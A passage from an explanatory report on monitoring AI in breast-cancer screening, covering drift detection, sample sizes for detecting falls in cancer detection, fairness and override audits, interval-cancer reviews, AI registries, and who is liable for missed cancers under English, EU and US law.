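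These limits are also reliable only if similar women attend every week. Kelly and colleagues found substantial variation from week to week, which makes drift harder to detect. One likely source is the changing share of first screens. In their stored examinations, first readers recalled 11.8% of women at a first screen and about 4.5% at later ones. If the share of first screens rose from 14% to 40% for a week, the overall recall rate would rise from 5.5% to 7.4% with no change in the reading. A service can avoid mistaking such a rise for drift by keeping separate limits for first and later screens. It should also calculate new limits whenever it deliberately changes the threshold, starting from the date of the change in the configuration record.

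When a rate crosses a limit, comparing the AI with the readers helps narrow down the cause. If both are flagging more women, the mix of women attending may have changed. If only the AI is flagging more, as in Scotland, the cause is more likely to be the software, its threshold or the X-ray machines. A service should also decide beforehand what would make it switch the AI off. The American College of Radiology (2026) includes such "stop rules" in its first practice parameter for imaging AI, along with an inventory of every tool and version in use.

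### How many women it takes to see a fall in cancer detection

Recall rates can stay normal while the AI and its readers miss more cancers. The following calculation, also illustrative, shows how many women a service must screen to detect a fall from 8 cancers found per 1,000 women to 6. It compares the service with a fixed standard of 8, using a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 if nothing has changed. With 80% power, the test would detect a real fall of this size four times in five.

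*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.008 × 0.992) + 0.842 × √(0.006 × 0.994)) / (0.008 − 0.006)]² ≈ 14,350

The service would expect 115 cancers among 14,350 women at the old rate and 86 at the new one. At 1,000 women a week, it would screen that many women in just over 14 weeks, then have to wait for the last recalled women to finish their tests. A service that screened 10,000 women a year would need about 17 months to screen the same number.

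A fixed standard makes the task easier than it usually is. If the service compared the new period with an earlier one of the same size, both rates would be uncertain and it would need about 27,300 women in each period. To detect a smaller fall, from 8 to 7 per 1,000, it would need about 60,000 women even against a fixed standard. The calculation also assumes a single test at the end. Testing every month until something looked wrong would produce far more than one false alarm in 20.

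A real fall may still have nothing to do with AI, since the women screened may have been younger and younger women have fewer breast cancers. English services therefore also report a standardised detection ratio, which is the number of invasive cancers found divided by the number expected at the ages of the women screened, and should be at least 1. Services that invite fewer than 20,000 women a year should combine at least three years of data for this ratio, and may use several versions of the AI in that time. The dates of updates can then be the only way to split the cancers between versions, and each version may have too few cancers to judge its performance.

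### Fairness between groups

An AI system can perform well overall and still miss more cancers in one group of women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking for this takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. With that many, the 95% confidence interval extends no more than five percentage points either side of the result, which matches the margin they set for calling the AI no worse than a human reader. Fewer may be enough if the AI is clearly better than the reader.

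For example, if the AI finds 90% of 150 cancers in one group, the interval runs from about 85% to 95%. Comparing two groups of that size is less certain because both estimates have errors. The interval for the difference extends almost seven points either way, so the AI could be five points worse for one group and an audit might be unable to show it.

Small groups fall far short of these numbers. The study by Kelly and colleagues included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, of whom 21 had cancer. The AI's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 points below the first reader's, and the result failed the formal test. That difference amounts to one cancer, so it is not evidence that the AI is either fair or unfair to these women.

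A service that screens 50,000 women a year would need four to six years to screen 10,000 to 15,000 women from a group that makes up 5% of them. Kelly and colleagues suggest analysing data in rolling windows of several lengths, with central oversight. The windows should not span a change of version or threshold. Pooling data from all the services that use the same version would be quicker, if they record ethnicity and configuration in the same way.

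Auditing false alarms takes much less time, because nearly every screened woman is free of cancer and counts towards the comparison. Ambinder and colleagues compared women who had previously had breast surgery, or had a metal or gel marker left from a biopsy, with women who had neither.

| | Neither | Earlier surgery | Biopsy marker only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 164 | 21 | 20 |
| Women without cancer | 19,123 | 2,626 | 2,473 |
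| Given the highest AI category, without cancer | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Given the highest AI category, with cancer | 49.4% | 42.9% | 40.0% |

Seven months of screening data showed that false alarms in the highest category had doubled, but that was too short a period to compare sensitivity, since the interval for women with earlier surgery ran from 24.5% to 63.5%. The software had marked scars and biopsy markers. Because it can mark only two findings on each view, the researchers suspect that these harmless marks could take the place of a mark on a cancer. Fairness checks rarely include earlier surgery or biopsy, but the finding matters for about a fifth of the women in this audit.

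A programme can also compare the cancer detection rate and the positive predictive value between groups. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a study of 306,839 mammograms, compared both measures by age, breast density and ethnicity. Neither measure requires knowing about missed cancers, so both can be calculated sooner than sensitivity. However, the detection rate will differ between groups with different cancer rates, even if the AI performs equally well in each.

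### Auditing the human decision

Readers can override the AI by dismissing a flag or by recalling a woman whom the AI has cleared. An audit should count these separately because they carry different risks, and because cleared women are so numerous that they would dominate a combined rate.

A reader who dismissed almost no flags would soon be obvious, because their recall rate would rise towards the AI's flag rate. A reader who almost never recalls women the AI has cleared is much harder to judge. In the German study, radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women whose examinations the software had tagged normal. A lower figure might mean that the AI clears very few visible cancers, or that readers have stopped looking for them.

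The two services below are invented. In each, the AI has cleared 10,000 women and the readers have recalled 1% of them anyway.

| Among 10,000 cleared women | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that a careful reader could see | 10 | 40 |
| Women recalled despite the AI | 100 | 100 |
| Cancers found in those women | 8 | 8 |
| Visible cancers left undetected | 2 | 32 |

Two services could have the same override rate and find eight cancers in 100 override recalls, even if service A has a good AI system and careful readers and service B has a worse system and passive readers. They would differ only in the cancers nobody acted on. Service B's cancer detection rate would be three per 1,000 lower than it could be, which might show within months, and interval cancers would follow. An override rate near zero is a stronger warning because it leaves few overrides to examine. If readers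 recall only two of 10,000 women the AI cleared, the service learns almost nothing about whether readers made the other 9,998 decisions independently.

To tell whether readers agree with the AI because it is right or because they defer to it, a service has to see what they do when it is wrong. If it stored readers' opinions from both before and after they saw the AI output, it can compare them. It can also test readers on old examinations with known outcomes. In a Milan study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately incorrect AI recommendations in around a third of cases. A service could run such a test outside live work, where wrong advice cannot lead to a missed diagnosis. Readers who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, so the test would probably underestimate how often they follow wrong advice in live work.

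An early audit can also make dismissing the AI's flags look safer than it is, because unnecessary recalls come to light much sooner than missed cancers. The audit will include nearly all the unnecessary recalls that resulted from overriding the AI, but few of the cancers missed that way.

Comparisons between individual readers need particular caution. In the AIMS experiment, about 4% of the flags that arbitrators rejected were for women with cancer. At that rate, a reader who dismissed 240 flags in a year would dismiss about nine for women with cancer, but an equally skilled colleague could dismiss anywhere from four to 15 by chance. Some readers also handle more difficult cases than others. For both reasons, large differences are a poor basis for ranking readers, though they are a good reason to review examinations together.

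An audit must also check where the AI placed its mark. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists could see the AI's output when they read mammograms, and 18 women they did not recall were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The AI had put ten of the 18 in its intermediate or highest category, but in seven of the ten it had marked the wrong place, so it would be misleading to count all ten as correct warnings that radiologists dismissed. In the other three, it had marked the cancer but given an intermediate score, as it did for about a third of the women without cancer. Half of the 18 cancers were found on extra MRI scans for women at high risk, and some of these may not have been visible on the mammogram.

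Ambinder and colleagues conclude that studies on stored images can overstate how many interval cancers AI would prevent, though three correct marks are limited evidence.

### Looking back after an interval cancer

English screening services already review interval cancers, and an AI look-back can build on that procedure. Under the NHS guidance *Breast screening*, at least two reviewers independently examine the earlier screening mammograms without seeing the images taken at diagnosis, and record anything abnormal and how suspicious it looks. They then use the diagnostic images to check whether they were looking at the right place. The AI's marks could influence reviewers just as the diagnostic images could, so they should see the AI output only after recording their opinions.

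| Category | Meaning | Share of interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | Normal or harmless appearance, no reason to recall | About 80% |
| Satisfactory with learning points | Visible with hindsight, but not all readers would recall | About 13% |
| Unsatisfactory | Obviously malignant, and all reviewers would recall | About 7% |

An interval cancer may also be unclassifiable, for instance when the diagnostic images are missing. Based on these shares, a service that screened 50,000 women and later had 150 interval cancers would expect only 10 or 11 in the unsatisfactory category. A sudden increase in that category after an update would be more worrying than the same increase in the satisfactory one.

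Once the reviewers have recorded their opinions, the service can use the decision record and the time of the AI analysis to find the software version and threshold. If that version still exists, the vendor should first rerun it on the stored images to check that it gives the same score. A different score would suggest that the images changed on their way to the AI, that a setting differed, or that the record lists the wrong version. The vendor should try other thresholds or newer software only after this check. A newer version may find the cancer, but that does not prove that the old one malfunctioned.

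If the old version is gone, the service has only the stored score and marks, and cannot tell whether the original analysis ran properly.

The next step is to compare what each reader concluded, in what order, and what was on the screen at the time. If the first reader found the woman's images suspicious, then changed the decision after seeing a low AI score, that is a different failure from never noticing anything, even though both records end in "no recall". The service should also use its findings to decide which other women to look for.

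| Finding | Likely explanation | Other women to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | Failed transfer or analysis | Everyone without a result, to confirm that two people read their images |
| Low score, and the same version repeats it | The AI does not recognise this cancer | Few can be traced, but the vendor needs the case |
| Low score, but the same version now gives a high one | Fault in the images, settings or record | Everyone the AI scored around that time |
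| Score just below the threshold | The threshold was too high for this cancer | Women with scores between the old and proposed thresholds |
| AI marked the cancer and a person dismissed it | Human judgement | Other flags dismissed for similar findings |
| AI flagged the woman but marked another place | The AI missed the cancer | As for a low score |

If the service rereads other women's mammograms, the readers should not know which examinations the fault may have affected. Readers who have just heard about a missed cancer will tend to see more suspicious signs. Mixing in examinations from before the fault would help, because readers will recall some of those women too, and only the excess recall among the affected women can be attributed to the fault.

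Any investigation of the AI must meet the English review's deadlines. A woman who has asked for the review's result should receive it within four months of the service learning of her cancer. If the vendor takes three months to restore an old version, at most a month is left for everything else, so the contract should set a time limit for reruns.

The category also determines what the service must tell the woman. The duty of candour legally requires English healthcare providers to be open when something has gone wrong. It applies to an unsatisfactory result, which the service must record as a notifiable safety incident. It can also apply if the woman had been recalled at her earlier screen and the assessment of the same site was inadequate. In the other reviewed cases, the service follows the disclosure of audit procedure, under which women can still ask for the result.

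According to *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, when the duty applies, the service writes to the woman and asks whether she wants to know the outcome. The letter must explain that screening is not completely accurate and offer a meeting, but it must not include the findings. She may decline and change her mind later. If she accepts, a specialist breast care nurse and a suitably trained clinician discuss with her whether the cancer could have been found earlier. The clinician must not have read her original images. By the same reasoning, the clinician should probably not be the person who approved the AI's threshold.

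The review category depends on what human reviewers can see, so a correct AI flag does not change it. Suppose the AI marked a faint sign, two arbitrators dismissed it, and the sign later proved to be cancer. If reviewers agreed that many readers would not have acted on the sign, the result would be "satisfactory with learning points" and the duty of candour would not apply on that ground. The woman might consider the dismissed flag the most important fact in her case. A service could include the flag whenever it shares a review and explain how many flags turn out to be false.

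Under English guidance, a single unsatisfactory interval cancer does not normally count as a screening incident needing further investigation. But a configuration fault can affect hundreds of women at once. If the look-back showed that the wrong threshold had been in force for a month, the case for treating the fault as an incident would be much stronger.

### What monitoring schemes have published

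England's national system combines interval cancers with screening results to calculate sensitivity and specificity each year, and gives services their own figures for comparison. It was built for a programme with human readers. To use it for AI, the programme would have to link every result to the AI's version and threshold. EDITH aims to develop this kind of monitoring.

In the United States, the American College of Radiology (2024) launched its AI registry, Assess-AI, in November 2024 and called it the world's first of its kind. The registry collects AI results, radiology reports and patient demographics, and monitors the imaging equipment and software versions, according to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*. A large language model reads each report and extracts whether the radiologist found, for example, a brain haemorrhage. The registry uses this as a "surrogate ground truth" and calculates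 how often the AI agrees with it. Each hospital can compare its rate with national figures and with similar hospitals. Each algorithm has its own dashboard, which is updated monthly, according to the College's *Assess AI Report User Guide*.

Agreement between the AI and the radiologist's report is a weak test of the AI if radiologists can see its output while they work. If they followed all of its advice, right or wrong, agreement would be perfect, so the registry could give its best rating to the hospital whose readers defer to the AI most. Hospitals can investigate cases in which the AI and the report disagree, but these would never include a cancer that both missed. A low agreement rate is more informative, since it means either the software or the readers are often wrong.

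The College's 2026 announcement lists breast density among the uses that the registry supports, but not finding cancer on mammograms. The College's descriptions explain how the registry works but give no results for any product. A version for breast screening would need cancer outcomes as well as reports. The College already runs a National Mammography Database, which AHRA, an association of imaging managers, lists in the same family of registries. Linking the two would be a natural way to start.

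Vendors also monitor their own products. Vara's *The Difference is in the Data*, the company's own account, describes meeting each radiologist once a quarter to review how often they overruled the AI and how often they accepted or rejected its alerts. The company checks these decisions against biopsy results and says it also has a link to the cancer registry. It compares the scores of confirmed cancers with those of examinations that never reached a consensus conference, to see whether the scores stay within the expected range. This is close to the override audit described above, but the page gives no figures. Biopsies cannot show within a quarter which dismissed alerts were cancers, and a company has an interest in radiologists following its software. A service should therefore hold the data itself and lead the review.

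Independent audits have published more so far. Before the software went live at Johns Hopkins, the vendor stated how many cancers to expect in each category. Ambinder and colleagues report the rates radiologists found. The rates below are for women without earlier surgery or biopsy markers.

| AI category | Expected cancers per 1,000 | Found per 1,000 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.6 (0.3–1.2) |
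| Intermediate | 4 | 10.4 (8.2–13.2) |
| Elevated | 167 | 136 (111–166) |

The software still sorted women into clearly different levels of risk, but the lower two categories contained more cancer than the vendor had predicted. Cancer may have been more common among women at this hospital than among those the vendor studied, so the table does not prove a fault. Either way, a radiologist there should not rely on the vendor's figures. The same group had earlier found no significant improvement in recall or cancer detection after the hospital introduced the AI.

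Figures from live programmes can be harder to interpret when they cover only one measure. The Australian state of New South Wales is replacing one of the two initial radiologists with AI for all first screening mammograms. *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026) reports that callbacks fell by 20% during the staged rollout. That would be a clear benefit if the programme found as many cancers as before, but a threshold set too high could equally have caused the drop.

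So far, no published example clearly shows routine logs revealing an AI fault in live breast screening. The Scottish machine upgrade comes closest, but researchers found its effect while testing the AI on stored images, before anyone relied on the AI. A fault in ordinary screening software suggests how logs might help. Sectra's *Q&A* (2025), the manufacturer's own account, describes the fault in mammography systems in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Earlier versions did not adequately prevent a user from accidentally pressing "Normal" twice in quick succession during arbitration. Some systems moved to the next patient automatically after the first press, so the second could presumably have applied to a woman whose images nobody had yet discussed. A service that stored the exact time of every decision could search for normal results a second or two apart and have someone recheck those women's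 mammograms.

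## Who is held responsible: liability studies and surveys

A woman whose cancer went unnoticed at screening may seek compensation from the reader, the hospital or screening programme, or the AI's developer. In England she would most likely claim against the hospital. In its September 2026 guidance, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, considers this far more likely than a claim against an AI developer. Its schemes cover the care that staff provide in their NHS work, so a reader in England would not normally pay damages personally, but could still face a complaint or an inquiry by a professional regulator. In the United States, patients often sue the radiologist.

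### What each party would have to explain

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues legal statements on new technology, concluded that the usual test of clinical negligence still applies when AI is involved (Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). Under this test, known as Bolam, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have acted the same way. A later case, Bolitho, added that the colleagues' view must be logically defensible. A reader would therefore probably not be negligent for missing a cancer that only some reviewers would have recalled. The hospital's duty is also "non-delegable", so it cannot avoid a claim by arguing that it left part of the work to an AI supplier.

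| Party | Main question | Facts needed from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Was the decision reasonable, given what was on the screen? | Opinions before and after seeing the AI's output, their times, and the reason for dismissing a flag |
| Hospital or programme | Did it set up and monitor the system with reasonable care? | Threshold, approver, tests, staff training, changes to the X-ray machines |
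| Manufacturer | Was the software defective, and did the defect cause the harm? | Version, raw score, marked areas, known error rates, warnings to the hospital |

The decision record and the configuration record can suggest that different parties were responsible. If an upgrade to the X-ray machines lowered the AI's scores and nobody retested the AI, the decision record would show that a reader missed a cancer after the AI gave a low score. Only the configuration record would show that the hospital had changed the machines without checking the effect. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to keep comprehensive records of which AI tools and versions they used and when. Those records would not be enough to settle a dispute about the threshold.

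A Florida case shows how responsibility can be divided even without a dispute about AI. A radiologist wrongly reported a woman's mammogram as normal after she found a lump. The hospital argued that he worked for an independent group, but the judge noted that the hospital had sent the result on its own letterhead. The parties settled before trial without admitting liability, with $5 million from the hospital and $2 million from the radiology group. NDTV's *She Was Told Her Mammogram Was 'Clear'* incorrectly calls the outcome a verdict in its headline.

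### What courts and mock jurors have decided

NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* reports two American rulings from 2026, but both concerned access to documents, not whether the AI had harmed anyone. In March a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm that it allegedly used to end payment for patients' care. In September a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent, whose navigation system for sinus surgery includes AI, in a dispute over redactions in its documents. The rulings suggest that a company's tests and internal warnings can become evidence.

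Since there are no verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to consider two invented lawsuits. One involved a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other involved a missed abnormality in a patient's chest, and the resulting delay in treatment led to the patient's death.

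The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. The brain case gave these results:

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
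| The AI also missed it, with its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the AI's correct finding raised the share who blamed him by almost 20 percentage points. The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks such figures help because people otherwise assume that AI is always right. The figures may also help because, if a system that seldom overlooks a bleed overlooked this one, jurors might conclude that the bleed was hard to see.

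He also found that participants who knew the AI made mistakes had more sympathy for radiologists who had contradicted it. The relevant figure for these radiologists is the share of flags that are false alarms. In the AIMS reader experiment, about seven of every eight AI flags were for women without cancer, by a rough calculation from the published percentages. A reader who had dismissed a correct flag would want a jury to know this. But the share depends on the AI's version and threshold, so a hospital without dated records could not say what it was on the day of the decision.

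The same team ran a follow-up with the brain case in 2026. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist found no bleed. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 74 of 140 did when he had looked both before and after. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single read, but the preprint's counts work out to 41%.

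That is a large difference for a change in procedure, although the experiment does not show whether jurors valued the independent first opinion or simply the second look. More than half of the jurors still sided against the radiologist who read twice. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce blame when the AI had also missed the abnormality. This matters for screening because, in a programme that gives women with low AI scores a single reader, many missed cancers would be ones the AI had missed too.

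*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment by other researchers, had broadly similar results. In 2020, 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose of a cancer drug. The advice was standard in some versions and non-standard in others, and the patient was harmed in all of them. According to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, participants judged doctors who accepted standard advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting non-standard advice gave doctors no extra protection.

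Agreeing with the AI was therefore the safer choice for the clinician in both research programmes. Participants read short scenarios, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. None of the scenarios involved a screening mammogram, on which signs of cancer may be much fainter than a brain bleed.

### How a record changes the case against a reader

If a radiologist records an opinion before seeing the AI's output, the record can later prove that the AI raised a flag and that the radiologist considered the decision to override it. Without a record of the AI's result, a jury would judge only the missed cancer.

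A stored AI mark could make hindsight bias worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that an abnormality can look obvious even to a layperson once someone has pointed it out. An AI mark would be particularly persuasive because the software made it before anyone knew the outcome. In Oregon, a jury recently found a radiologist negligent for missing a mass on a woman's annual breast-screening scans two years in a row, and her family received $7.8 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass*. The article does not mention AI, but a stored AI mark around the mass on the first year's scan would presumably have made the radiologist's defence even harder.

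A more detailed record can also help the reader. In AIMS, some AI flags marked the wrong place. If the record contained only "AI flag dismissed", these would look like ignored warnings, but the stored location would show that the AI had not found the cancer either. Reading times are more ambiguous, because a review of 30 seconds or less, which was common in the Scottish GEMINI study, may be enough for an expert comparing two mammograms but could sound careless in court.

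A hospital worried about lawsuits might prefer to delete the AI's output once the reader has decided. That would remove evidence against readers who dismissed a correct flag, but it would also remove evidence that could help readers misled by a low AI score and women who want to know what happened.

### Whether blame could lead to more recalls

Fear of blame gives a reader a reason to recall a woman flagged by AI, even if the flag looks wrong. A healthy woman who is recalled has a few anxious weeks and some extra tests, but is unlikely to sue. If she has cancer and was not recalled, the record will show that the reader dismissed the flag. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

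A small increase in caution could affect many women. Arbitrators in AIMS rejected about 2,400 AI flags. If they had accepted a random tenth of these to protect themselves from liability, they would have recalled about 240 more women, about nine of whom had cancer. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 4.4%.

Direct evidence that records or lawsuits have this effect in breast screening is lacking. The closest experiment is a small study of chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, which varied whether the AI's results would be kept or deleted. The researchers made the AI wrongly report four cases of disease as normal.

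| Condition | Disease missed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 0.4–16.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 17.7–38.1% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 21.5–46.9% |

Wrong AI advice clearly led radiologists to make errors, but the difference between keeping and deleting the advice could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it suggests pressure to agree with the AI, whatever its advice. Keeping records could then raise recalls among women the AI flagged and lower them among women it cleared, so the overall recall rate might hardly change.

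Readers in the German and Scottish live studies often dismissed the AI's flags, so they do not seem to have been afraid to disagree with it. But they were taking part in research, and had probably never seen a colleague lose a case over a dismissed flag. A service could check for defensive recalls by comparing the share of flags its readers dismiss before and after it introduces detailed logging, if the AI's version and threshold stay the same.

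### Elish's argument about the nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human closest to it, even when that person could barely control the failure. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and shield the system from scrutiny, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

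Elish's argument draws on aviation. Regulators certify an autopilot, but no certificate covers how the autopilot and the pilots work together. An accident may arise from that interaction even if the autopilot does everything its certificate requires. Investigators then find no recognised fault in the machine, so "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot", as Elish writes in a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). The same work applies her idea to a fatal crash in 2018, in which an Uber test car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

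*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a legal counterpart to Elish's idea, the "liability sink". A patient may sue the clinician because the clinician is the easiest to sue, even if others had more influence over the AI. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) also gives Elish some support, reporting that people blame AI systems for harm, but less than they blame humans.

The argument fits breast screening partly because an AI system is expected to miss some cancers, so a single miss is not a malfunction. When the system gives a woman with cancer a low score and her only reader agrees, the software has not visibly failed, and the reader is the obvious person to blame. Yet the reader probably did not choose the software, its threshold or the use of one reader instead of two.

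In other respects, a mammogram reader has much more control than a safety driver, who may have only moments to react. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which is about military teams, describes how operators can end up in a moral crumple zone when they have to decide too quickly, have the wrong information, or understand what is happening but feel unable to influence it.

When none of this is true, naming a responsible clinician protects patients, because one person has a clear duty to look properly and the woman has someone who can explain the decision. NHS Resolution expects clinicians to always check an AI result before acting on it. The senior readers in GEMINI could do this because they had the marked areas, the authority to dismiss the flag and, usually, earlier mammograms. A single reader working through hundreds of low-score examinations has the authority to recall any woman, but may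 not have time to check each examination properly and cannot know whether a recent update has made the AI miss more cancers.

Elish's objection therefore applies most strongly to holding the reader responsible for the whole arrangement. Whoever approved the threshold should be responsible for it, and the reader should be responsible for a single decision only if the service gave them a fair chance to disagree. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare took a similar view in September 2026. According to Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, the Commission recognised the danger of a liability sink and said that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage.

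### When the manufacturer has to pay

Product liability law may allow a woman to seek compensation without proving that the person who read her mammogram was at fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the Directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so a woman's rights may depend on when the company first supplied the software that scored her mammogram.

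Under the Directive, if a claimant has enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies after an obvious malfunction, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. If a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is so complex, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

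Suppose a company updates its software in 2028 and the AI begins to give low scores to images from one make of X-ray machine. A woman is later diagnosed with an interval cancer that reviewers can see on her earlier mammogram. She could ask the court to order the company to disclose its test results for the update. The company could not escape liability by proving that the original version had worked, because it controlled the update. It also could not reduce her compensation on the grounds that the radiologist had missed the cancer too, although national law might let it recover some of the money from the hospital.

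She would still have to show more than a missed cancer. Courts ask whether the product was as safe as a person is entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect AI to find every cancer. Under the Directive, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. But a newer version that finds the cancer does not by itself make the old one defective.

The disclosure rule is also limited to evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a hospital that merely uses the software is not normally a defendant under the Directive. If the hospital holds the threshold history, the woman may need other national rules to obtain it. A manufacturer that had lawfully deleted its logs after six months would have nothing to disclose, and might avoid the presumption for that reason. The woman has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect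 and the company responsible. Her right usually expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

A hospital could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the software without the company's consent and then put it into service. It is uncertain whether changing a threshold could ever count as a substantial modification, but a record of who authorised the change would be central to the argument.

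English law gives patients less help against software companies. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) explains that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Taskforce thinks the Act would cover AI built into a physical product but generally not AI sold on its own. NHS Resolution adds that product liability law may not cover harm that takes years to appear, as a missed cancer can. It tells hospitals to make sure their contracts let them recover money from the manufacturer. Medical Protection was disappointed that the National Commission did not recommend specific changes to this law. The government has not yet responded to the Commission's report, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

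### What patients and clinicians want

The National Commission found that the public broadly supports AI in healthcare, but only with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about its use. The summary in the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) is about healthcare in general and does not cover how many people should read a mammogram. Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner and the Commission's deputy chair, says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that patients want AI to support clinicians rather than replace them, and want clear accountability when something goes wrong.

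*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of interviews and similar research, found that patients were unsure whether developers, hospitals or clinicians would be responsible for an AI error. They also wanted to be able to challenge the AI's conclusions. One patient said that the doctor always has a responsibility to check, because the AI is "just a tool".

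HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the Commission's call for evidence received 761 responses and that 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation was sufficient. People who choose to answer such a call often have strong views, so the percentage does not describe the general public.

Clinicians disagree about who should be responsible. *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* asked junior doctors about a harmful event in which a clinician had used AI.

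| Who is responsible | Share of junior doctors |
|---|---|
| The clinician alone | 38% |
| The clinician and the hospital or health district | 24% |
| The clinician and the AI developer | 21% |
| The hospital or health district and the AI developer | 14% |
| All three | 3% |
| The AI developer alone | 0% |

In total, 86% held the clinician at least partly responsible. Judging from the percentages, only about 29 doctors answered, and they were not breast readers. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* found that the share of respondents who raised concerns about accountability when AI causes a misdiagnosis ranged from 12% to 85% across surveys of doctors who perform colonoscopies, so an average is of little use.

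Most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, as Verboom acknowledged. Surveys of this preference do not establish that a human reader makes screening safer, or how many cancers an arrangement would miss. Nor does the preference favour two readers over one, and the MASAI trial found more cancers with one reader and AI for most women than with ordinary double reading. However, a trial cannot settle whether women should have to accept a result that no person has checked.

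Women's preferences could still affect safety by changing how many attend. If a programme let AI clear women without a human reader and some stopped coming as a result, it could find fewer cancers even if the software read every image as well as a radiologist. A survey that asks women whether they would accept AI reading measures this risk only roughly, because some who object would still attend. A programme would learn more by comparing attendance among women whose invitations describe different reading arrangements.
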